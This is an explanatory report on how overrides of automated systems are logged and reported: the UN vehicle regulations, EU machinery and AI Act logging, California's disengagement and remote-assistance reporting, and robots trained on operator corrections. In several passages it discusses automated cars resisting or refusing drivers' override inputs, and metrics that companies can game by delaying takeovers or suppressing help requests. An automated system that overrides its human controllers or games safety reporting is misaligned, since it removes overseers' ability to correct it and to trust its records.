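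The detailed rules in Regulation 157 limit how the driver can override the system, although the introduction states that the driver can do so "at any time". Steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration. This threshold depends on whether the driver seems attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. Braking harder than the car is already braking always overrides its speed control. Pressing the accelerator may also override it, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements.

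The car may also reduce or suppress any input that it calculates would create an imminent collision risk, and it may delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. The regulation defines an imminent risk as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. For a stationary obstacle, this means one closer than

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is about 28 metres at 60 km/h and 130 metres at 130 km/h. After a severe failure, manufacturers can use other strategies if they declare them and an approved testing body assesses them.

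The case for suppressing a driver's input resembles the case for locking out a fighter pilot's roll commands during an automatic recovery. A driver who wakes suddenly and swerves towards a lorry is safer if the car resists. But the car's decision to resist depends on its sensors, as the automated decisions on the 737 MAX and Qantas Flight 72 did. A car that falsely detects a vehicle in the next lane could resist a driver who is steering around a real obstacle. The DSSAD would record that the car had suppressed an input, but it doesn't have to store how hard the driver steered or what the car's sensors had indicated.

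### One handover, entry by entry

In this invented example, a car on a motorway asks its driver to take over and then crashes.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:14:02 | Activation |
| 08:31:40 | Transition demand: unplanned event |
| 08:31:50 | Minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 08:31:53 | Deactivation: brake while holding the wheel |
| 08:31:55 | Collision detected; crash recorder triggered |

The car drove itself for almost 18 minutes and requested a takeover 15 seconds before the collision. It began to stop ten seconds later, the shortest wait the regulation allows unless there is a severe failure. The driver took control 13 seconds after the request, two seconds before the collision.

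The entries don't identify the unplanned event. The car has to issue a transition demand as soon as it detects such an event, but the log shows when the car issued the demand, not when a better system would have detected the event. The car must also strengthen its warning within four seconds, and no entry confirms that it did.

The entries also do not show whether the override helped. Braking counts as an override only if the driver brakes harder than the car. The same entry could come from a driver who hit a stopped lorry because the car had been slowing too gently, or from one who panicked and braked so hard that someone ran into the car from behind. The override would probably count as warranted only in the first case. The crash recorder could distinguish the two cases because it measures the direction of the impact. The regulation requires that investigators be able to retrieve the last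 30 seconds of DSSAD entries alongside the crash recorder's data.

The DSSAD also records time only in whole seconds, so the driver's two seconds of control could have been anything from just over one to just under three. Its clock may also be wrong by a second, which matters when investigators compare its record with another car's dashcam footage. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second.

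These seconds can have legal consequences. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from a British transport research company, explains that if the record shows the automation was in control, liability in Great Britain falls on the company authorised to answer for it rather than on the person in the driver's seat. In the example, the driver had been in control for only two seconds after 18 minutes of not driving, so the last entry before the collision is not proof of who was at fault.

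Manufacturers can't easily avoid liability by having the automation switch off just before an impact, because it has to keep driving during a transition demand until the driver takes over or the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre. A severe failure may be an exception.

### What Regulation 185 adds

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, including those in vehicles with no driver (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, covers buses and lorries as well as cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the text consists of a proposal the forum circulated in April and amendments it adopted in June.

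The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. Connected Automated Driving had wrongly expected it to enter into force in about a month. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), this text binds no country until that country writes it into its own law.

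The main addition to the recorder is more detailed data. TRL describes two layers, time-stamped events like those in Regulation 157 and a time series of more detailed measurements, which the vehicle saves when triggered by something such as a collision or the system abandoning the drive. In April 2026 the experts drafting the rules agreed to make images compulsory too, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The June amendments changed the data-recording specifications again, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so the seven-second figure may differ in the adopted text.

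In the invented crash, images triggered by the collision would start at 08:31:48 and show whether there was a stopped lorry ahead. But the car issued its transition demand eight seconds before the images start, so they might not show what prompted it.

The choice of trigger also determines which overrides are recorded in detail. A recorder triggered only by collisions saves no images or measurements when a driver brakes in time to avoid one. Its detailed evidence would come almost entirely from overrides that failed, which would make drivers' interventions look less effective than they are.

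A near-miss trigger would help with this. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a European Commission proposal from November 2025 for a trigger based on time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 15 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Ordinary driving often produces short times too. In October 2026 the Commission presented tests on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The measure scored 0.832, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. Since normal driving is so much more common than crashes, most recordings would still come from normal driving.

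Trade bodies for carmakers and their suppliers have objected to sensitive recording triggers for lorries and buses. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argue that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash, and that a trigger based on it would fire too often for a vehicle to store the recordings for several months. They would prefer to use detected collisions and one other trigger, such as the airbag system. That would save storage but lose most of the successful overrides. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full recordings of every collision and a random sample of the hard-braking events.

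Regulators have also not settled how far a person can override these systems. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the ETSC proposed amendments because readers could misread the text as requiring the vehicle to start handing over control whenever the user asks. Under their proposals, the vehicle would gradually reduce its control as the user took over, and could take back full control if the user wasn't driving safely. In some cases it could cancel the handover, but it would have to tell the user why.

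This makes an override more like a request. If regulators accept it, the recorder should also store the requests that the vehicle refuses. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower its override rate by making the vehicle refuse more of them. A new working group has taken on both the regulation and its recorder, and holds its first meeting on 7 December 2026. Its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

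### What the record is for, and who may read it

The drafters agreed in 2022 that the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the automation was in control (GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022)). People can also use the data to settle liability.

Regulation 157 is better suited to the secondary use, determining who was driving in a crash, than to monitoring safety. Monitoring requires records from thousands of cars rather than one, and the regulation leaves access to those records to national law. Regulation 185 goes further by requiring manufacturers to report to the authorities. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the permitted conditions, and manufacturers must submit follow-up reports within 30 days where required and safety data every year. Their list does not include overrides,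 although the EU already collects data on overrides of speed assistance.

AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, wants manufacturers to publish disengagement rates and near misses, roughly as California has required for test cars. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, says that the DSSAD data and the other required documents could create an "unprecedented legal burden", because American courts give people who sue a company broad access to its records. It wants protection for trade secrets and internal safety analyses.

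The second request has some merit, since engineers who expect a court to read their analyses may write less candidly. That is a weaker reason to withhold the DSSAD entries themselves, which record what happened on a trip rather than engineers' opinions about a design. Publishing totals for each software version would reveal little about how the software works.

Owners also have an interest in the data. Guidance for the new regulation says that a vehicle with manual controls should let its user see when the automation was on or off, but that data protection rules may restrict access to the times (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The restriction is understandable, because an employer or a spouse could use the times to see when somebody was driving. But a driver accused of speeding at 08:20 needs the time to show that the car was driving itself, so whoever was using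 the car should be able to get it. Regulation 157 has a neater rule for crash data. If national law requires anonymity, the recorder gives each event's time relative to the crash and leaves out the date.

The recorder overwrites its oldest entries first, so how long the data last depends on how often the driver uses the automation. Regulation 157 sets no minimum period, but according to a footnote, regulators were considering a capacity of 2,500 entries, equivalent to about six months of use. If each use of the automation produces an activation, a transition demand and a deactivation, 2,500 entries cover 833 uses, or about five and a half months at five uses a day. A driver who switches the automation on and off 20 times a day in heavy traffic would fill the recorder in about six weeks, so if a fine arrived two months after the event, the relevant entries would already be gone.

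Regulation 157 requires a "reason" for each entry, but for an override this is only the control the driver used. Asking drivers why they took over could reveal causes such as motion sickness or distrust. But asking at the moment of takeover would distract them, and they would probably not answer frankly if a court could later read what they said. Doctors who had to explain why they overrode prescribing alerts mostly picked a stock phrase. Drivers seem more likely to answer honestly if the question is optional, comes after they have parked, and the answers are stored separately from the crash data.

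### Factory machines and high-risk AI

Two EU laws will soon require logs in other kinds of automation. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 to new machinery, from woodworking saws to industrial robots. The AI Act has separate articles on logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles.

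| Law | What the log must contain | How long | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Each override, by the control used | Until overwritten | Since January 2021 |
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the software upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, for self-evolving control systems | Data on safety-related decisions | One year | 20 January 2027 |
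| AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months, unless other law sets a different period | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |

The Machinery Regulation probably doesn't require a log of operator overrides. It requires a record of data "generated in relation to an intervention" but doesn't define "intervention". The same clause covers uploads of safety software and requires records to be kept for five years after the upload, so the word most naturally means a change to the control system. If a technician installs new safety software on a robot on 1 March 2027, the record has to be kept until March 2032. If an operator stops the robot the next day because it is about to drop a part, the law probably doesn't require an entry.

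The regulation also requires that people can correct a machine with self-evolving behaviour "at all times", but it doesn't require the machine to record the corrections. Manufacturers have to provide the logs only when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and only to show that the machine complies with the safety requirements. A factory that wants to learn from its operators' overrides will need to keep its own log.

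The AI Act leaves a similar gap. Article 14 gives the people who oversee a system the power to override its output, but Article 12, which covers logging, doesn't mention overrides. Its most detailed requirements are for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Those logs must record who verified each result, but the article doesn't require them to record whether that person agreed with it.

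Suppose a hiring system rejects 400 applicants and a recruiter reverses 30 of the rejections. A log of only the system's outputs would show 400 rejections, but not which 30 were reversed and were therefore most likely to be errors. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and a regulator could reasonably insist that these include reversals. This part of the Act mostly doesn't apply to cars, which are left to vehicle law.

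## Driverless cars in California: disengagement reports and remote assistance

The EU's AI Act requires logs that may leave out every override. For more than a decade, California instead required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report each disengagement, meaning each time automated driving ended during a test because the driver took over or the system stopped driving. The state dropped this requirement in April 2026. By then, thousands of cars were operating in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and the people who helped the cars when they had difficulty worked in offices, some on another continent.

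### What test companies reported

From 2014, companies with testing permits had to file annual reports of when safety drivers had taken control because of a technical failure or another concern, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also reported the miles they drove.

Khan, LeMaster and Najm's 2024 study for the US Department of Transportation, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, lists what each entry in a disengagement report contained: the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who ended automated driving (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and the cause in the company's own words. The entries had no field for what the car was about to do, what happened next or which software version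 was running.

The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found company rates over the years ranging from one disengagement every 5,000 miles to three every mile.

Disengagement rates vary so widely between companies that an average across them means little. From September 2014 to November 2018, test cars drove 3.67 million miles and disengaged 159,840 times, or once every 23 miles. But two companies reported about 147,000 of those disengagements, so the average mostly reflects their cars.

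The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports excluded tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also excluded all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service, so the data stopped covering a company's cars once they were good enough to go into service.

### Fifty miles or five thousand with the same software

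In a hypothetical example, a company's software makes an error that calls for a takeover once every 100 miles on city streets and once every 1,000 miles on freeways. Its test drivers catch every error. Cautious drivers also take over needlessly once every 100 miles, and relaxed ones once every 1,000. Without a takeover, one error in five would have led to a collision or traffic violation. The table shows what the company could report after 10,000 miles.

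| Route | Drivers | What the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Cautious | Every takeover | 200 | 50 |
| Freeway | Cautious | Every takeover | 110 | 91 |
| Freeway | Relaxed | Every takeover | 20 | 500 |
| Freeway | Relaxed | Takeovers that prevented a collision or violation | 2 | 5,000 |

A rival's software might make half as many errors, but if the rival tested it in the city with cautious drivers and counted every takeover, it would report 150 disengagements, or one every 67 miles. That rate would be 75 times the first company's lowest rate.

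All three factors varied in California. Khan and colleagues found that the share of disengagements on ordinary streets fell from about 60% in 2022 to 24% in 2023. Many safety drivers had instructions to take over if they had any doubt. Each company also had its own definition of a reportable takeover. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where the result would have been harmless.

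Waymo's rule resembles the test for a warranted override, and its count may be a better measure of safety than a count of every takeover. But the count can't be compared with those of companies that used a broader definition, and outsiders had no way to check the simulations.

Publishing a disengagement rate also gives companies a reason to improve the rate without improving the software. Moving tests to an easy freeway takes less work than fixing errors at city junctions. A company that sends its cars to the hardest junctions learns more per mile but reports a worse rate. The most dangerous incentive is to have test drivers wait longer before taking over, which improves the rate but leaves them less time to prevent a crash. The rate also improves if drivers miss some errors altogether. The reports would not reveal whether a company had told its drivers to wait.

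### What researchers learned from the reports

Khan and colleagues analysed 8,216 disengagements from 2022 and 6,562 from 2023. Humans started 86% of them on average. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description of the cause, because companies reused the same phrases.

The total number of reports fell by 20% from 2022 to 2023 because Apple filed fewer. Apple's count fell from about 5,980 to 3,194, taking its share of all reports from about 73% to 49%. The count for all other companies rose by about half, from roughly 2,240 to 3,370. Judging whether any company's cars improved would also require data on its miles and routes.

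The researchers sorted the descriptions by the part of the driving task that went wrong. Over the two years, the largest category was prediction, or guessing what other road users will do, at 24%. Planning the car's own path accounted for 21%, and perception and general system problems for 17% each. The shares were unstable, with planning falling from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The industry is unlikely to have solved most of its planning problems in a year. Some companies had left the programme, others had joined, and those that stayed may have changed their wording.

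One company's wording can affect how common a

 type of problem appears in the reports. Bosch joined in 2023 and wrote 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions. Most of Bosch's descriptions were about control, meaning how the car carries out its plan, and control rose from 11% of all distinct descriptions to 28%.

An earlier study, which Khan and colleagues summarise, drew a more useful distinction in the 2021 reports, between insufficiencies and faults. It attributed 69% of disengagements to insufficiencies, where everything worked as designed but the design wasn't good enough, as when the software misjudged where another car was going. Only 14% came from faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. The cause was unclear in 9%, and in the remaining 8% the system correctly ended automated driving by itself.

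### Thirty disengagements in 236 kilometres

Researchers who have the car's own data can learn much more about its disengagements. In September 2025, Seegert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested a Volkswagen van running open-source driving software on a fixed route of up to 9.9 km, with city streets, country roads and a stretch of highway. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a remote operator could also guide the car. The van had 30 disengagements over 26 rides and 236 km, or one every 7.9 km.

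Afterwards an expert went through the recordings and assigned each disengagement a cause and one of five levels:

- a critical failure, where a crash or similar danger was imminent
- a precautionary takeover, where the car was misbehaving but would probably have recovered
- a traffic violation with no immediate danger
- a deadlock, where the car had stopped safely but couldn't continue
- an unnecessary takeover, where the car was driving safely and legally

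The causes call for very different repairs.

| What happened | Times | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Software lost track of an object that was still there | 8 | More robust tracking |
| Software misread a traffic light | 4 | A better light classifier |
| Stationary vehicles blocked the lane | 6 | Telling a parked car from a queue |
| Another vehicle hid oncoming traffic | 2 | Planning for traffic the car can't see |
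| Connection between software and vehicle failed | 3 | Hardware repair |
| Estimated position drifted by about 2 metres | 1 | Unclear; probably satellite positioning |
| Driver took over without need | 6 | Showing the driver how confident the system is |

The disengagement rate counts every event equally, whatever its severity. Solving only the problem of stationary vehicles would cut disengagements by 20%, but the car was standing still safely in those cases. Repairing the hardware connection would cut disengagements by only 10% but improve safety more, because two of those three failures happened while the car was steering and nearly sent it into the edge of the road.

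A component can test well and still cause frequent takeovers. The car passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, a success rate of 98.7%. The full route has 13 lights, so at that rate the chance of at least one disengagement at a light is about 15% per trip.

Seegert and colleagues attribute the six unnecessary takeovers to drivers' lack of trust. Five happened as the car approached an object it had detected. But the same software lost track of objects eight times in 236 km, and in one case the car began to accelerate towards a bus. A driver can't know whether the software will keep tracking an obstacle ahead, and waiting to find out may leave too little time to brake. Taking over early was probably good practice, even though the recordings later showed that it wasn't needed.

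The study covered only one route, which can't represent all driving, and the expert's ratings were partly subjective and didn't draw on the drivers' own accounts. The researchers also left out two rides because they knew the car's laser-based object detection wasn't working. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of the software, but it was also a choice about what to count, and the rate would probably have been worse with those rides included.

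### California's new rules

The rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 replaced disengagement reports with reports of other events. The state could instead have asked companies to classify disengagements by cause, using the list that Khan and colleagues had offered as a template for consistent reports. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some of the new provisions took effect at once and others would follow over the coming months.

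| What companies report | When it applies |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to it |
| Immobilised vehicle | Driverless testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | Testing, with or without a driver, on public roads with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| Miles driven | Testing and commercial service |

Companies also have to report crashes, and police can issue a notice to a company whose car commits a moving violation.

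In its February outline of the rules, the DMV defined hard braking as a deceleration above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 m/s. A car that slows from 35 to 28 mph in 0.6 seconds barely meets this definition. The measure will include some emergency takeovers, but not those in which the driver steers away or brakes more gently. It will also include correct braking, such as for a child who runs into the road.

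The biggest gain is that companies now report miles and immobilised vehicles for cars in commercial service, which the old reports left out. Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before applying to put a car into service. For heavy vehicles, each figure is 500,000. These distances are modest for judging safety, since by the $3/n$ rule, 50,000 miles without a particular failure shows only that it happens less than about once every 17,000 miles. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

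### What goes missing with precautionary takeovers

Industry commenters argued that disengagement reporting was burdensome and produced too many reports of routine events unrelated to safety. The California DMV agreed, and its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and that the new data will reflect performance problems instead of operational decisions or conservative safety practices.

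The best argument for leaving cautious takeovers out of the published record is that it removes a reason for companies to discourage test drivers from making them. Under the old rule, each one could make a company's record look worse. The DMV's criticism of the old data is also fair, since researchers could learn little from thousands of copied phrases.

But a company must now decide which takeovers were a response to a system failure, which the DMV describes as a "malfunction or degradation" that prevents the system from driving reliably. In the Munich test, the three hardware failures and the drifting position would clearly qualify, while the six unnecessary takeovers would not. The other 20 are open to argument, such as when the software lost track of a bus or couldn't tell a parked car from a queue. The company could therefore report anything from 4 to 24 of the 30 disengagements. If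 companies include only faults, most of the problems in the 2021 reports would go unreported.

A precautionary takeover can also be an early sign of a real problem. If drivers keep taking over at the same junction, the software may be making an error there that they interrupt before it develops. If those takeovers aren't recorded, the first recorded sign of the error could be a crash after the company has removed its drivers.

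The DMV can ask a company about specific incidents only if it knows they occurred. It would be better if companies gave the department a confidential total of all takeovers, with recordings of a random sample of those they left out of their disengagement reports. Nobody could rank companies by the total, so it would put less pressure on drivers, and the department could use the sample to check whether companies were applying the definition of a disengagement honestly.

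### Human help from a distance

Even the new reports on immobilised vehicles may leave out much of the help that people give driverless cars. The rules refer to a stopped car that needs manual intervention, which includes a person driving it away or, for a car without a steering wheel, help from a remote driver. The DMV's explanation doesn't mention advice from a remote assistant, so a car that gets moving again after such advice would apparently go unreported.

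NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. In remote driving, that person does some or all of the driving, such as steering and braking. California rewrote its definitions of both terms to match the engineering standard that the NTSB also uses.

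Most remote assistance begins with a request from the car, so it resembles a handover request, except that the car keeps control. Some responses still act as overrides. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, the car stops, sends a description of the situation and proposes a plan, which a remote agent can approve or replace with another path. Approving the plan doesn't change where the car goes, so only a replacement that the car follows is an override. A useful log would count approvals and replacements separately.

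### Seven companies asked the same question

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff, including how often remote sessions take place and how many of them change the vehicle's driving plan. None of the seven disclosed these figures, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | Can staff control the vehicle remotely? | Reason for not giving a rate |
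|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | It varies; operational details are proprietary |
| May Mobility | No | It changes quickly, isn't comparable and could mislead; confidential |
| Motional | No | None given |
| Nuro | No | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Trade secrets |
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph | Trade secrets; the number of requests is "not material" |
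| Zoox | No | None given |

Most of the companies emphasised that the vehicle decides whether to follow advice. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Markey's office published this response together with the other companies' replies.

Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is stopped or almost stopped, and only after other measures have failed. If a Waymo car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, an agent can prompt it to creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February that it had used this tool only in training. An agent who chooses when the car moves and at what angle is doing more than giving advice, though Waymo doesn't call this remote driving.

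All seven companies said they record or log remote sessions, so they have the data to answer Markey's question. May Mobility is right that the figures wouldn't currently be comparable, since one company might count a check for litter in the cabin and another only a change of route. California's disengagement reports had the same problem. The solution is to agree on a common definition rather than withhold the numbers.

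Waymo argues that the number of requests for remote assistance is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That is a good reason to also publish how many requests agents answer and how many of those answers change what the car does. Waymo's claim to trade secrecy has some merit, because rates by city and time of day would help a competitor follow its progress, but a single national figure each year would reveal much less.

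The figures that companies did disclose barely narrow down the rate of remote assistance. Motional wrote that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. For every 100 interactions in 2022, then, about 90 were for obstacles and 10 were for other reasons. If the other 10 stayed constant, the total would now be about 11, but if the 90 obstacle cases stayed constant, it would be 1,500. The first explanation is much more plausible because Motional improved its cars' ability to avoid obstacles, but the percentages alone can't establish it.

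Waymo's figures allow a rough upper limit on how often remote agents answer its cars' requests for help. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. (At that pace, the fleet would match a year of California's reported test miles in a little over two weeks.) Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every 3 miles driven. If they were busy a quarter of the time, it would be one for every 11 miles. The true rate could be far lower, since agents also do other tasks, such as checking whether a car is occupied.

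According to Markey's report, frequent assistance is a sign that cars are less autonomous than companies claim. That may be true, but publishing only the number of requests would have the same flaw as publishing the disengagement rate. Companies could most easily lower the number by making cars request help less often, including when they should request it. Regulators would also need to know how often remote assistants gave wrong answers.

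The report also criticises delays in the connection. In its reply, Waymo gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote staff. Research cited by Senator Edward J. Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph, a car travels nearly 5 metres in that time. When a car has stopped to request help, a delay of this size matters much less than whether the agent interprets the scene correctly.

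### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop and wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

A Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited for an answer, another vehicle passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the car followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

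This account comes from the NTSB, which describes its findings as preliminary and hasn't determined the probable cause. In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence contributed. The agent's location makes both less likely, because Waymo's American centres have the shorter delay and the agents he describes as lacking US licences work overseas.

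Markey's office has stronger reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But this safeguard is weakest when the car requests help because its software can't interpret a situation with confidence, since it is then much harder for the software to reject a wrong answer.

One remedy would be for the car to act on a "yes" immediately but require a second agent to confirm a "no", because a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait briefly, while a wrong "no" could kill a child. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 cases and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. Their errors may not be independent, since both agents would be looking at the same pictures.

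The car in Austin was right to stop, but it might have left too soon even without the agent's wrong answer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator a month before the incident, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early. Waymo had already updated the software on the affected cars.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March. In November the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no citation involving a school bus since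 March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final NTSB report is likely to take 12 to 24 months.

If the same thing had happened in California, it probably wouldn't have appeared in either the old or the new reports, unless a police officer issued a notice. The car had no test driver to take over, didn't get stuck and, as far as the NTSB's account shows, didn't brake hard. The only detailed record of the override would be in Waymo's log. The company measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and a quick "No" would score well on handling time.

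## Robots trained on their operators' corrections

In a plant or a hospital, an engineer reads the override log and decides what to repair. Developers of learning robots instead use the log to train the controller, so an override can directly change how the robot behaves the next day. The training software therefore has to include assumptions about what an override means and what it means when nobody intervenes.

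A learned controller, which robotics researchers call a policy, takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next movement. Developers usually start by training it on demonstrations, in which people operate the robot by remote control. They then repeat a loop:

1. The robot attempts the task while a supervisor watches.
2. If the attempt goes wrong, the supervisor takes over, for example with a joystick, and hands control back once the robot is out of trouble.
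3. The log stores the sensor readings and the action at each time step, and marks whether the action came from the robot or the human.
4. Software retrains the policy on the enlarged log.
5. The robot runs the new policy, and the loop starts again.

The log may still lack the robot's proposed action. *BEE* (2026), a paper on training robots with corrections, describes a method that replaces that action with the human's in the stored data. This may be enough for training, but without the robot's proposed action, nobody can check later whether the human's was better.

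### From demonstrations to takeovers

When a policy trained only on demonstrations drifts slightly off course, it reaches situations that no demonstration covered, and its errors compound. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act and asking an expert for the right action in every situation it reaches. This requires a lot of work from the expert, who has no control over where the robot goes. In 2019 Kelly and colleagues proposed HG-DAgger, a human-gated version in which the expert takes over at will and the policy trains on the expert's actions.

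*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task, and return control once the robot is past it. Its training method therefore gives corrections extra weight.

### What a takeover implies about the seconds before it

HG-DAgger does not use what the robot did while the expert was only watching. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argued that those actions are also evidence. They assume that the expert considers some combinations of situation and action good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays within them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. They therefore treat the absence of a takeover as approval, and a takeover as evidence that the actions just before it were bad.

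The policy learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. The log puts three kinds of constraint on $Q$, where $B$ is a fixed threshold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{if the action was good enough,}\\
Q(s,a) &> B && \text{if it was bad,}\\
Q(s,a) &< Q(s,a') \text{ for every other } a' && \text{if the human chose } a.
\end{aligned}
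$$

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. A good-enough action costs $\max(0, Q-B)$, for example, and a bad one $\max(0, B-Q)$.

Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to carry a cup to a shelf, and the log stores ten steps a second. The supervisor takes over at second 12 and gives control back at second 15. The software treats the steps logged in the three seconds before a takeover as bad.

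| Seconds | Who acted | Label | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Robot | Good enough | 90 |
| 9–12 | Robot | Bad | 30 |
| 12–15 | Human | Imitate | 30 |
| 15–20 | Robot | Good enough | 50 |

HG-DAgger would learn from 30 of the 200 steps, and Spencer and colleagues' method would learn from all of them. If $B$ is 0 and the policy gives the robot's action at second 10 a cost of −0.4, the penalty is 0.4. Training raises that cost, which makes the robot less likely to repeat the action in the same situation.

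Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. HG-DAgger learned the turn with 223 steps of human driving and their own method with 311, but the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its steering was about 60% jerkier, probably because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. However, the researchers had told their expert to intervene as consistently as possible, which made the test favourable to the assumption.

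### Late, inattentive and habitual takeovers

If a cup starts to tip at second 5 and the supervisor doesn't react until second 12, the software labels the mistake good enough. Labeling the eight seconds before the reaction as bad would include the mistake, but it might also include dozens of harmless steps.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise simulated cars. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. At other times the supervisor saw a small error and waited to see whether the policy would recover. The researchers expect supervisors to wait like this more often as their trust grows. On a simulated highway, the policy trained with Spencer and colleagues' method crashed or left the road on every run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. On a roundabout it did slightly better than HG-DAgger, so late takeovers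 don't always ruin the method.

In Zhu and colleagues' own method, supervisors rate how late they were on a four-point scale. This cut the highway failures to 34%. They also trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of data with low, average and high delay. The policy's average score was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay, so a slower supervisor can produce a worse robot even with the same amount of correction.

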